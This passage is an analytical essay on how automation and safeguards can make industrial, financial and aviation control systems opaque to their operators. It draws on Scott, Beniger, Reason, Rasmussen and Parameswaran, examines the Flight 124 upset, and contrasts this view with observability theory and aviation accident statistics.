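# How complex automated systems become unreadable to their operators, and why efforts at control can make this worse

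## Legibility, control and the human operator

Automation is the use of machinery to run a process without moment-to-moment human work. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading. A refinery's control system opens and closes valves to keep temperatures steady, and software in a data centre shifts work away from failed computers. People remain responsible for these systems. The operator, such as a pilot, a control-room technician or an on-call engineer, is the person who supervises the system and must act when it fails.

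Companies automate and monitor processes partly to make them easier to see and steer. For several decades, accident researchers have described how the controls can become so elaborate that operators no longer understand them, and so cannot diagnose a failure or step in safely. Ashwin Parameswaran, who writes the blog Macroresilience, made this point most directly in 2011 and 2012, arguing that efforts at control can themselves make a system unreadable. Others reply that automation has made flying and industry safer on balance, that poor feedback is to blame, or that nobody ever fully understood complex systems. The dispute began with cockpits and nuclear plants and now includes power grids, banks, cloud computing and AI. One of its central terms, "legibility", comes from a book about states and peasants.

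### What the foresters counted

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott calls land, people and goods "legible" when an official can count them, record them and act on the record without knowing the place. Rulers want whatever they rule to be legible, and land registers, fixed surnames and standard weights help make it so.

Scott opens with scientific forestry, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed in the late eighteenth century to secure a steady income from timber. Old forests were hard to plan around because they held a disordered mix of species and ages, and because villagers also used them for grazing, fodder, medicines, resin and charcoal. The foresters measured only the volume of saleable wood. In one method, a line of assistants walked through the forest with nails in several colours, one for each size of tree, and drove the matching nail into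 every trunk. They subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with to find how many trees there were of each size. The foresters then used tables based on a standard tree to convert these counts into volumes of wood.

The foresters then changed the forest itself. They cleared the underbrush, cut down the mixed stands and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows and all at the same time. The new forest matched the tables, so a manager could forecast its yield from an office. Crews who knew little about the place could plant and fell it.

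A rotation, the time from planting to felling, takes about eighty years for spruce. The first rotation grew very well, and the method spread, but the second grew noticeably worse. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Production fell because the first crop had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The litter, dead wood, insects and fungi that the foresters removed as clutter, or never counted, had kept that soil fertile. Later foresters tried to replace some of what was lost by hand, with nesting boxes for birds and transplanted ant colonies.

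Counting with nails gave a fair inventory of the wood, and the forecasts looked good for eighty years. The problems came from what the tables left out, and the people who planted the first spruces died before they could learn of them.

Scott criticises planning that shuts out local knowledge. He did not conclude that officials should stop measuring things, and in an excerpt from the book he disclaims any blanket case against bureaucratic planning. He calls local knowledge metis, a Greek word he uses to mean the practical skill and acquired intelligence that people bring to surroundings that keep changing. Sailing, shearing sheep and riding a bicycle all need it. A novice who had studied full instructions for riding a bicycle would still fall off, because the rider has to make tiny corrections that only practice teaches. Metis suits situations that are broadly alike but never identical, where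 a rulebook covers what they have in common and a practised person handles the differences.

Scott also makes the stronger claim that formal order is always to some degree "parasitic on informal processes" that the formal scheme does not recognise and cannot create. The spruce plantation was almost literally parasitic, since it fed on soil that no planner had made or recorded. An industrial equivalent would be a plant that runs smoothly because experienced staff quietly correct for things the manual omits.

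A machine is legible to a person to the extent that they can see what it is doing and understand what it can do. Scott's forestry example explains only part of the argument about automation. His foresters simplified the forest, and their own tools, a box of nails and a table of volumes, stayed simple enough for anyone in the office to follow. The argument about automated systems is that the tools of control become complex too. A history of industry better explains how those tools multiplied.

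### The crisis of control

In *The Control Revolution*, the sociologist James Beniger (1986) defined control as purposive influence towards a predetermined goal, a definition that covers both a thermostat and a tax office. Control in this sense always involves processing information, to compare the present state continually with the goal, and two-way communication, to send out commands and receive reports. The word "control" comes from a medieval Latin verb for checking something against the rolls, the paper cylinders that served as official records.

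James Watt's steam governor of 1788 regulates an engine's speed with a few pieces of metal. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and pull on a linkage that narrows the steam valve. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. Engineers call this closed-loop feedback, because each adjustment changes the engine's speed, which in turn determines the next adjustment.

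A governor can regulate the speed of one engine, but it cannot coordinate a whole railway. Before steam power, even large economies depended on people, draught animals, wind and water, which limited the speed of production and transport enough that a merchant or master could keep up by watching and talking. Steam raised the speed and volume of both, while the means of gathering and passing on information lagged behind. Beniger called this gap the crisis of control. According to the publisher's summary of his book, the symptoms included fatal train wrecks, lost shipments and freight cars that went missing for months.

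Railway managers responded to the crisis with timetables, lines of reporting and written rules. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a reader's summary of the book, lists the measures adopted by the Western Railroad, an early American line: synchronised watches to govern train movements, regular data collection, regional offices with firm lines of authority, and formal rules for making decisions.

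The Erie Railroad in 1855 shows why large railways needed formal systems of management. At the time, small American railways were making profits and large ones were losing money. Daniel McCallum, the Erie's general superintendent, blamed management, according to Willamette University's account. The superintendent of a fifty-mile line could be out on it constantly, knew every employee personally and could settle each question as it arose, so almost any system would do. These habits failed on a line of five hundred miles. McCallum split the Erie into geographical divisions, each with its own superintendent, and required detailed reports to headquarters, where a small staff coordinated the divisions. He also drew a diagram of who answered to whom, which may have been the first organisation chart of an American business. The other large railways soon copied his system.

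Beniger's *The Control Revolution* describes the growth, from the nineteenth century on, of technologies and organisations for steering fast industrial processes. They include bureaucracy, the telegraph, Herman Hollerith's punched cards for the 1890 census and, eventually, the computer. Beniger also noticed that controls came to need controls of their own. He treated even rulebooks, which are not machinery in the ordinary sense, as technology of the same family as the governor, because he thought of all control as programming. *Image of Control (II)*, an essay on the book, gives the example of rush-hour traffic, which Beniger explained by programs at several levels, from the timers in the traffic lights to the traffic laws and the drivers' habits.

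The same essay objects, fairly, that much control involves no program. A shock absorber, once bolted in place, steadies a car without taking measurements or making decisions. This objection usefully narrows the problem of opacity. A mechanic can understand a shock absorber completely from its physics, but the operator of a device that measures, applies rules and then acts also has to find out which measurement it used, which rule it applied, and whether that rule still suits the circumstances.

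In a 1995 review of *The Control Revolution*, Shalizi praises the historical detail, especially the case that railways, the first part of the economy to move at industrial speed, caused a dramatic jump in information work. Shalizi also complains that the book covers almost nothing outside America and has very little on armies, which depend on command. The complaint about armies has some force, since the Willamette account credits Prussia with first learning to manage huge military organisations. Whoever was first, the same mechanism applies to automation. When a process outruns the people steering it, they respond by adding a layer of information handling.

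Each such layer has to leave things out. Beniger, following the sociologist Max Weber, called this rationalisation and defined it as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". The German foresters did both, first ignoring the underbrush in their tables and then destroying it on the ground. McCallum's headquarters could not know every brakeman, and the divisional reports were meant to make that unnecessary. Beniger saw a gain that Scott's readers can easily miss. A large organisation that tried to take account of every particular would be overwhelmed, and the Erie had been losing money under the old habits. But Beniger also observed that the restored control was more centralised than what local people had lost.

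### From handling the process to supervising the machine

Someone who regulates a steam engine by hand turns a valve, listens, watches and turns it again. After a few months, that person has some metis, a feel for how this particular engine responds. Once a governor regulates the engine, the attendant's job is to watch it and step in if the governor sticks.

Computers spread this change through whole industries. The psychologist James Reason described it in *Human Error*, in a passage that Macroresilience quotes at length. At first the human was the prime mover and the computer the servant, but these roles have largely reversed. Operators now spend most of a shift checking that readings stay within normal limits. Reason repeats the engineer Jens Rasmussen's dry remark that automation has "promoted" people to supervision and long-term planning. This work separates them from the process, which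 they learn about through a computer interface. In many accidents, they received too much irrelevant information and could not find what they needed.

Safety equipment further distances operators from the system they control. Many hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, meaning several independent safeguards, so that no single fault causes an accident. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) called this protection against single failures an enormous engineering achievement, but saw a drawback in that elaborate defences make a system opaque to those who control it. This is an expert's judgement from the study of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and nobody had measured opacity before and after the defences were installed.

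*Human Error* divides opacity into "not knowing what is happening and not understanding what the system can do". Cruise control in a car can involve either problem. A driver who has not noticed that it is on does not know what is happening. Another driver knows that it is on and can read the set speed, but does not understand what the system can do, because he is unaware that this model may fail to brake for a stationary lorry. A brighter indicator light would help only the first driver.

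Every part of Watt's governor was in plain view, but its attendant might still not understand why the engine behaved as it did. A governed engine sometimes surges, racing and slowing in turn, and watching the governor's arms swing does not explain why. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell analyzed the stability of governed engines in his 1868 paper "On governors", when Watt's device was eighty years old. *Image of Control (II)* describes Maxwell's paper as the first mathematical analysis of a feedback control system.

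Reason's distinction has spread beyond nuclear plants. The University of New Mexico's course on medical error, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, teaches that systems with more automation and more defences have become opaque in these two ways.

### Legible to whom?

Whether a system is legible depends on who is trying to read it. Villagers knew the old German forest far better than the forester did, including which plants were medicinal and where animals could graze. The straight rows of spruce were an improvement only for the person using the table. On the Erie Railroad, detailed reports let headquarters follow five hundred miles of track that no single person could walk, but they gave a brakeman no information about that day's train.

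Automation complicates legibility because people must understand both the process and the machinery that controls it. In a chemical plant, for example, operators might once have walked among the vessels, reading gauges and turning valves. The owners then install thousands of sensors and a computer to act on their readings. Managers in another city can now follow output and energy use by the minute, the designers have diagrams of the control logic, and the computer takes in more measurements than any crew could collect on foot. The process has become more legible in these respects, but the control machinery is less legible to the operator than the old valves were. The operator now sits at a screen that shows a selection of the readings. If a valve closes unexpectedly, the cause may be a change in the process, a faulty sensor or a software rule that the operator has never seen applied.

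An engineer who says monitoring has made a plant more transparent and an operator who says the plant has become harder to understand may both be right, because they are talking about legibility to different people, and often about the legibility of different things.

People elsewhere often create the conditions an operator has to read. Reason cites an analysis in which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American nuclear industry body, examined 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Most began in maintenance work or in decisions by managers and organisations. These figures don't measure how well anyone understood the plants, but they do show how much an operator would have to know besides the process itself, such as what the maintenance crew did last month or what the designer assumed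 years ago.

A system can become more complex without becoming opaque to its operator. A designer can add thousands of parts behind a display that shows the operator exactly what matters, and most drivers manage well without knowing how their engines time the fuel. But an operator who has to take over from a failing controller needs to understand more than most drivers do, including roughly what the controller was doing and why it stopped.

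## The argument that control systems become unreadable to their operators

Parameswaran made his case in two essays. "People Make Poor Monitors for Computers", published on Macroresilience in December 2011, compares airline pilots with traders in financial derivatives. "The Control Revolution and Its Discontents", published in 2012, extends the reasoning to the whole economy, using Beniger's history and definition of control. Parameswaran saw big data and algorithms as the last stage of the project that the railway managers had begun. In his account, Ford systematised production and distribution and linked them through feedback, and the clothing chain Zara runs a more complex and adaptable version of the same scheme.

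His central claim, called the backfire thesis here, is that efforts to make a process readable and controllable can produce a control system that is unreadable to its operators.

### The loop

Parameswaran did not number his steps, but the two essays together give this order:

1. A company wants closer control of a process. It collects more data and writes algorithms that cover more cases, so that rules replace people's judgement.
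2. The operator's feedback gets weaker and less intuitive. The controller corrects small disturbances before anyone notices them, and the operator rarely sees the result of an action of their own.
3. Something happens that the designers did not foresee. The operator has to take over with little warning and little practice, and handles it badly.
4. The company patches the algorithm, gathers still more data or automates more of the job. It may also add redundancy, meaning spare components that take over when one fails. Managers tend to read the failure as human error, which gives them another reason to automate.
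5. The new rules and spare components interact with the old ones, so the system becomes more complex and the feedback poorer again. Complexity of this kind is endogenous: it comes from the system's own earlier fixes and controls, not from new demands in its environment.
6. Operators who no longer practise a task lose the ability to do it, which is called deskilling. Their successors never acquire it.
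7. Beyond some threshold there is no orderly way back. The old manual tools would now go to people who cannot use them, and other parts of the system have come to depend on the automated version. Parameswaran expected such a system to change course only by way of a collapse.

In Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013), Parameswaran argues that companies keep having people supervise machines, even though this erodes skill, because the damage arrives a generation late. The first people to supervise an automated system learned the work by hand. They are often the keenest to automate the dull parts, and they can usually tell when the machine is going wrong. Their replacements, who have only ever watched, are less able to do so. By then, returning to manual work would make performance worse, at least at first, so further automation looks better to managers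 whenever they compare the two. *Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a 2026 paper, applies the deskilling argument to AI in critical infrastructure and adds a second worry, that AI will develop abilities beyond any current human expertise.

The fullest example of the loop in the essays comes from derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Traders have long priced options with the Black-Scholes-Merton formula, which assumes, among other things, that prices never jump. Traders know this is false. Macroresilience reports that experienced traders still chose models that resembled the formula, because they could see where it went wrong and adjust for it. Parameswaran quotes Paul Wilmott's opinion that most of the supposed improvements were "just better at hiding their faults".

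Banks then wanted to trade more of these contracts, and more complicated ones. That meant giving pricing systems to novices and salespeople, who lacked the experience to correct a crude model. A trader who adjusts a simple model by judgement can also commit fraud more easily, which worried the people responsible for controls. So the banks brought in complex models, which experts use little better than beginners do. When one of these models fails, managers blame the humans and add more automation and safeguards.

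This account of how a trading floor becomes opaque is plausible, but it fits the fifth step badly because much of the complexity it describes comes from outside the control system, from higher volumes and stranger products. Beniger's point that controls come to need their own controls could explain only the remaining complexity.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori observed that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, but find them repellent when they are almost human. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. Parameswaran applied the same curve to automation. As a company automates, its performance rises for a long time, while skilled people use the machines as tools. Performance falls when the machines do nearly everything and people step in only for emergencies. If automation ever became perfect, performance would rise again, since nobody would need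 to step in.

Macroresilience therefore locates the problem in control that is almost perfect. Parameswaran did not dispute that a perfect control system would be desirable, but he doubted that anyone would reach it safely, because the last stretch runs through the valley. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman, whom the 2011 essay quotes, made the narrower point that people find errors harder to detect and recover from as reliability approaches 100 per cent without reaching it.

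Many critics of automation say that it exchanges frequent small failures for rare large ones. Suppose an old factory loses £1 million to minor stoppages every year, while a new one loses nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and £200 million in the other. The median year has improved, but the average annual loss has doubled to £2 million because of the one disastrous year. An observer with twenty years of records would probably see only the improvement.

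Parameswaran made the stronger claim that the typical year eventually gets worse as well. A fragile system needs spare capacity and backups at every level, and these cost money whether or not anything breaks. He expected the economy to swing between periods that are efficient but fragile and periods that are robust but wasteful, with each kind getting worse from one cycle to the next. He also thought that people respond to a safety margin by taking more risk, so a disaster can become as likely as it was before the margin existed, and also larger.

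Parameswaran offered no figures for these claims, and his essay grants that the performance of automated systems had so far become "vastly better" even as human performance suffered, so the fall in median performance is a forecast. When a reader of the 2011 essay objected that airliners were not falling from the sky, he replied that performance in air travel would probably not collapse, because the worst case there is bounded and the complexity is lower than in social systems. Most of his vivid examples come from aviation, including the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, but by his own account the severe version of his thesis is unlikely to apply there.

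### The fallacy of defence in depth

The part of the argument about safeguards has the strongest scholarly background. Jens Rasmussen used the term "fallacy of defence in depth" for a side effect of having several safeguards. James Reason repeated the idea in *Human Error*, where Parameswaran found it.

People can work very reliably when their slips have immediate, visible effects that they can correct. A technician who connects a sensor wrongly on a simple machine finds out when the machine malfunctions. If the machine has a backup sensor, the same mistake becomes a latent fault, one that shows no effect until other conditions join it. Months later, somebody leaves a valve shut on another safeguard, and that goes unnoticed too. Because the barriers absorb single faults, nobody learns that there are now fewer of them.

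Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, added an economic reason to expect decay. Everyone in a company is under pressure to save time and money, and neglecting one safety barrier out of several saves both without visible harm. How far one department can safely cut depends on what the others have cut, which it usually cannot see. Before the ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, for example, different people had made decisions about its stability, cargo, passenger numbers, port procedures and timetables, each trying to run their own part economically. Rasmussen concluded that the organisations involved in Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl had drifted towards an accident that some other trigger would have caused if the first had not, and that these disasters were not coincidences of independent errors.

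A small calculation shows how much it matters whether anyone sees the faults. Suppose a chemical plant has an emergency shutdown system with two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Each channel fails once in ten years on average, and the failures are independent. Failures stay hidden until engineers test both channels once a year and repair whatever they find.

The chance that a given channel has failed *t* years after a test is about 0.1*t*, and the chance that both have failed is about (0.1*t*)². Over the year, this second chance averages (0.1)²/3, or roughly 0.3 per cent. Put another way, both channels fail in about one year out of a hundred. When they do, the second failure comes on average eight months after the test, which leaves the plant unprotected for the remaining four months. A third of a year in every hundred years is about 0.3 per cent of the time.

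Suppose a single channel has the same failure rate, but is wired so that a failure shows at once and a technician repairs it within a day. It is down for a tenth of a day per year on average, or about 0.03 per cent of the time. That is about a tenth as long as the pair with hidden failures.

| Arrangement | Share of time with no working channel | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, faults hidden until a yearly test | 5% | 18 days |
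| Two channels, faults hidden until a yearly test | 0.3% | 29 hours |
| One channel, faults shown and repaired in a day | 0.03% | 2.4 hours |
| Two channels, each fault shown and repaired in a day | 0.0000075% | 2.4 seconds |

The last row shows that redundancy regains its benefit when faults are visible. If each channel reports its own failure and technicians repair it within a day, both are down together for about two seconds a year. When faults are hidden, two channels are still about fifteen times better than one, but the owner gives up most of what the money for the second channel could have bought. More frequent tests also help, because the hidden pair's downtime grows with the square of the interval between tests. Testing every fifteen weeks would reduce that downtime to the level of the single visible channel.

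These figures suit standby equipment, which has to work when an emergency comes. For equipment in constant use, how often service stops altogether matters more. On that measure, the single channel fails once in ten years, the hidden pair about once in 100 years, and the reporting pair about once in 18,000 years. So redundancy protects passengers in the air even when it conceals faults, though much less than it would if the faults were reported.

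Assuming that two channels fail independently makes every two-channel arrangement look more reliable than it is. Two copies of the same software can fail at the same moment for the same reason. Rasmussen's cost pressure is also a common cause, since a company that skimps on maintaining one channel will probably skimp on the other.

Parameswaran proposed a different remedy in a reply to a reader. He argued that engineers should not use redundancy to protect against non-critical errors, because people otherwise get no "teachable moments" before the catastrophe. The 2012 essay repeats this as a rule of thumb, to save slack for failures that can kill, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure in advance which those are. If the only aim is to keep faults from being hidden, reporting them is better than following this rule, because it preserves both the spare channel and the information. But a fault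 report sent to a technician gives the operator no practice in handling the fault, so better reporting does not prevent the operator's loss of skill.

Reporting everything to everyone would not work either. The reader, Bryan Willman, pointed out that a laptop's hard disk corrects enormous numbers of errors, sometimes many per second, and that no person could use a list of them. Parameswaran accepted that no general solution was correct. A designer has to decide which faults matter and who needs to hear about each, which can be hard.

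### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 left Perth for Kuala Lumpur. About eighteen minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed on autopilot through 36,500 feet, the crew saw a low-airspeed message. The speed display then showed the aircraft close to both its maximum speed and a stall. The nose rose to about 18 degrees and the aircraft climbed rapidly to about 41,000 feet, while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots and the stall warning went off.

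The captain disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, responded by increasing thrust, and the captain pulled the levers back by hand. The crew pressed the switches that disconnect the autothrottle, but it kept turning back on because they had left a separate pair of arming switches on. Attempts to use the autopilot again upset the aircraft further. The captain flew back to Perth manually and landed safely.

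*In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the upset to an electronic unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit had six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, more than it needed, so that it could keep working if some failed. Accelerometer number 5 failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one gave falsely high readings, and the software excluded it. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005. Neither of these later failures would have added a new message to the one the maintenance computer recorded in 2001.

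About a second before the upset, accelerometer number 6 failed as well. The software correctly stopped using it, but an old programming error then caused the software to start using number 5 again. The record of the 2001 failure was still in memory, but the software did not check it when the box restarted after losing power. The box lost power whenever someone shut down the aircraft's electrical system. The flight controls now received false acceleration readings in all three directions, marked as valid, and acted on them.

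The programming error had been in every version of the software, but in version 3 other functions happened to suppress its effect. The manufacturer revised those functions for version 4, in December 1998, to make workshop repairs easier, and exposed the error again without knowing it existed. None of the certification tests reproduced the sequence that triggered the error, in which one accelerometer failed high, the system restarted, and a second failure followed. Parameswaran's fourth and fifth steps describe this episode well. An improvement to the fault-handling software interacted with an older part of the same software and produced a hazard unrelated to the weather or the flight.

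Handbooks for other Boeing types contained a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which listed simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings as a symptom. Boeing left the checklist out of the 777's handbook because the aircraft's redundant design was supposed to make such a malfunction impossible. The pitch and roll displays and the standby instruments were correct throughout, but the crew could not tell which indications to trust.

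Johnson and Holloway concluded from this, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, that if engineers conceal a first fault because the crew need not act on it, training and manuals are unlikely to cover what happens after a second. They added that they did not object to redundancy. The flight computer compared the false figures with those from a separate backup unit and took a middle value, which softened the first lurch. Analysts had concluded during development that the errors this function guarded against could not occur, and Boeing kept the function despite judging it unnecessary.

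Parameswaran wrote that the fallacy of defence in depth was exactly what had occurred on Flight 124, which is nearly right. Faults did accumulate for four years while the system kept working, but the maintenance computer logged a message about an internal failure that any engineer with a ground terminal could read. Some airlines replaced the box as soon as they saw that message. Others waited, as the rules allowed, because the three-day deadline for replacing it began only when a fault message reached the crew's display. The ATSB records that Boeing described earlier replacement as an economic decision and not a safety one.

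The Flight 124 incident also depended partly on chance, because it required an accelerometer to fail in an unusual way. The manufacturer found four other boxes of the same type in which two accelerometers had failed, and none of them had put out false data.

Two of the seven steps, deskilling and the inability to roll back, are missing from the case. The captain took over abruptly, in a situation that nobody had trained for, and flew the aircraft home by hand, so Flight 124 is no evidence of deskilling. The software was also rolled back. On 29 August 2005, four weeks after the upset, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered all operators of the 777 to install version 3, the older software in which the error had no effect. The airline told its crews to check for failed accelerometers before departure, and later added unreliable-airspeed exercises to their simulator training. Boeing added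 the missing checklist in December 2006. Parameswaran had in mind a return to an older division of labour between pilots and computers, which is much harder than reverting to an older program. Anyone who claims that complex control systems cannot be rolled back therefore needs to specify which part they mean.

### What kind of claim this is

Parameswaran, an essayist, assembled the backfire thesis from Reason, Rasmussen, Beniger and journalists' accounts of air crashes. He did not measure complexity or legibility in any system before and after a change. Some of his sources were cautious about their own part of the argument. Reason compared latent failures to germs that lie dormant in the body until something else triggers the disease, and suggested that complex, opaque systems harbour more of them. He added that simpler systems need fewer such faults to cause an accident because they have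 fewer defences. He also called the comparison "far from being a workable theory", and it would be worth little if investigators could find latent failures only after a disaster.

One part of the thesis is close to arithmetic. If a safeguard masks faults and nobody looks for them, they last longer, and the chance that two overlap goes up. The other links between the steps are empirical claims, and any of them could fail in a particular industry:

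- More data and better algorithms weaken the operator's feedback. A designer could use the same data to improve it.
- Fixes add complexity faster than redesign removes it.
- Supervisors lose skills that they would need in an emergency, and training does not make up the loss.
- After a threshold, going back is nearly impossible without a collapse.
- Typical performance eventually declines, along with the rare disaster.

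Deskilling may depend on how the work is divided. Steve Waldman, commenting on Macroresilience, imagined one pilot in charge of fifty drones, so that some drone would often need help. Parameswaran agreed that this could give the pilot enough practice if the pilot only answered calls for help and did not have to watch all fifty. The machines would be as automatic as before, but the operator would stay busy with the hard cases, so the loop would stop at the sixth step.

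The threshold is the hardest part of Parameswaran's argument to test, because he never said where it lies. He held that fixes make a catastrophe rarer but do not rule it out. A long safe period would be expected if he were right, but also if the system had really become safe, so a good safety record cannot quickly refute him. His claim about typical performance is easier to check, because a decline would show up in routine statistics from ordinary years.

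He called it ironic that a project to increase legibility should end in illegibility, but this is less ironic if the system becomes legible to some people and not to others. On the 777, the box's fault log let airlines plan repairs around their timetables, and the crew had fewer messages to deal with in flight. Engineers on the ground could learn that something inside the box had failed, but the pilots could not until the upset. An instruction to check for failed accelerometers before departure was enough to give the pilots this information.

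Such an instruction would not remove a harder kind of illegibility. One reader, Adrian Walker, suggested writing financial models in plain English so that they could explain their results step by step. Parameswaran answered on Macroresilience that he might understand every line of every module of a large program and still have little idea how the whole would behave. This is the second part of Reason's opacity, not understanding what the system can do, and it can affect designers as much as operators. For example, nobody at Boeing or its supplier knew that the software could start using a sensor again after rejecting it.

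Parameswaran used Scott's vocabulary, including "legibility" and "high-modernist", Scott's term for the faith that experts can redesign society on rational lines. But their arguments differ about what is damaged. Scott's officials harm both the thing they control and the local knowledge of it. For Parameswaran, the thing controlled may be healthy. The wings and engines of Flight 124 worked properly, but the machinery for controlling them had become too intricate for the people in charge of it.

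In each argument, the damage appears late. The first crop of spruce grows well on soil that the new method does not replace, and the first supervisors of an automated system do well on skills that it does not replace, so early results are a poor guide. A forester could at least learn from the second crop that the soil had gone. In an automated plant or cockpit, the loss of skill may not show until the controller fails and somebody has to take over.

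## The argument that monitoring and automation make systems safer

Control engineers usually argue that instruments show operators things that were always hidden, and that automatic controllers handle events people were always too slow for. Nobody saw the temperature in the middle of a sealed reactor vessel, or the voltage along a thousand kilometres of cable, until somebody installed a sensor, and some faults spread in less time than a person needs to read a dial. Parameswaran instead compared today's operator with an earlier one who turned the valves by hand and knew how the plant would respond. Engineers can support their view with a mathematical theory of what measurements reveal and several decades of accident statistics.

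### Working out what no sensor measures

A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines its future behaviour. For a cart rolling on a straight, frictionless track, the state is its position and speed, and an input is any push on the cart. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea of observability. A system is observable if its equations and a record of its inputs and outputs over some period are enough to determine its state.

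Linear systems, whose equations contain only sums and fixed multiples of the variables, have a simple test. Engineers write the equations as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu  
y = Cx

where x lists the n numbers in the state, u the inputs and y the sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, B how the inputs change it, and C which parts of it the sensors pick up. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. Its top rows describe how the readings depend on the state, the next rows how the readings' rate of change depends on it, and so on down. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has full rank, meaning that it contains n independent rows, one for each unknown.

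The cart has n = 2. Its position changes at a rate equal to its speed, and its speed stays constant unless someone pushes it, so A has the rows [0 1] and [0 0]. The two possible sensors give different results:

```
Measuring position          Measuring speed
C  = [1  0]                 C  = [0  1]
CA = [0  1]                 CA = [0  0]
rank 2: observable          rank 1: not observable
```

An engineer can work out a cart's speed from a position sensor alone. If the sensor reads 3 metres and then 5 metres one second later, and nobody has pushed the cart, its speed is 2 metres per second. But a speedometer alone can't show where the cart is, because a cart that started at 3 metres and one that started at 300 metres would both give the same steady reading of 2 metres per second. A longer record or a better algorithm would not help. The engineer needs a different sensor, or at least a known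 starting point.

A well-chosen sensor can therefore reveal things that nobody measures directly, which is a strong argument for installing it. If a system passes the test, the readings contain enough information for a computer to calculate the system's state, provided that the equations are right, the inputs are known and the sensor is accurate. But the test gives only a yes or no, so a system can pass even when noise in the readings makes the calculated state too rough to use.

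The condition about accuracy matters most for safety. Suppose the position sensor has a constant error of unknown size, and the engineer adds this error to the state as a third unknown. The matrix now needs rank 3 but still has rank 2. A cart at 3 metres with a sensor that reads 2 metres too high gives the same reading as a cart at 5 metres with a perfect sensor. A second position sensor would reveal a disagreement but not which sensor was wrong. With a third, the computer can reject one bad sensor's reading, as long as the other two agree. Aircraft designers fit spare sensors partly for this reason.

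The theorem concerns the information in a record, so a plant can be fully observable to its computer and still confuse its operator, who cannot do the algebra while a fault is spreading. A designer can have the computer do the algebra and display the result, which deals with Reason's first kind of opacity, not knowing what is happening. The theory does not cover his second kind, not understanding what the system can do, because the test for observability assumes that somebody already knows the system's equations.

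### The aviation record

Commercial aviation has the best long record of safety under increasing automation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts large commercial jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The accident rates below are ten-year averages, which for the first two generations come from the last years when those aircraft still flew in large numbers.

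| Generation | In service from | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (early 1980s) |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (late 2000s) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, computer navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with automatic limits | 0.04 (2025) |

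In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer connects the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. It normally blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range of speed, angle and load. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back, and the computer will hold the wings just short of a stall. In an older jet, the pilot has to find that point by feel, and pulling too hard makes the aircraft drop.

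Most airline pilots will face such an emergency at most once in a career. An airline that relies on skill needs every crew to have it, including tired and average ones. Automatic limits protect all crews, as long as the computers and sensors work. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91 per cent lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Better monitoring had already helped. Generation 3 introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings, and the rate at which crews flew working aircraft into the ground was 87 per cent lower than for generation 2.

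Airbus has an interest in these figures, since its own aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025. Some of its choices also make generation 4 look safer. It counts the Boeing 737 MAX as generation 3, although in the two MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, an automatic system pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. It leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. If generation 4 aircraft made about 150 million flights over the decade, which is a rough guess, counting all three crashes against them would raise their rate to about 0.06 per million flights, still only about half the rate for generation 3.

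Separating the effect of automation from everything else that improved is harder. Jets in the 1970s had less reliable engines and flew under cruder air traffic control, and their airlines had probably never taught crews to work as a team in the cockpit. Nobody can attribute the whole fall from 2.45 to 0.04 to cockpit technology, and Airbus itself attributes part of it to regulation, training and safety culture. Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer, because both rates cover the same ten years and the same airspace. Even so, the older aircraft may fly for poorer airlines or into worse airports.

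Between these two generations, fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 91 per cent and fatal runway overruns and veer-offs by 60 per cent. The difference is weak evidence that the automatic limits helped, because the two falls would probably be more alike if the newer aircraft had merely gone to better airlines. But the 91 per cent figure compares whole lifetimes, so it counts generation 3's accidents from the 1980s, when training was worse. It also excludes crashes that Airbus attributes mainly to a system failure, which would probably include any caused by faulty automation. The automatic limits very likely save lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

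### Amalberti's paradox

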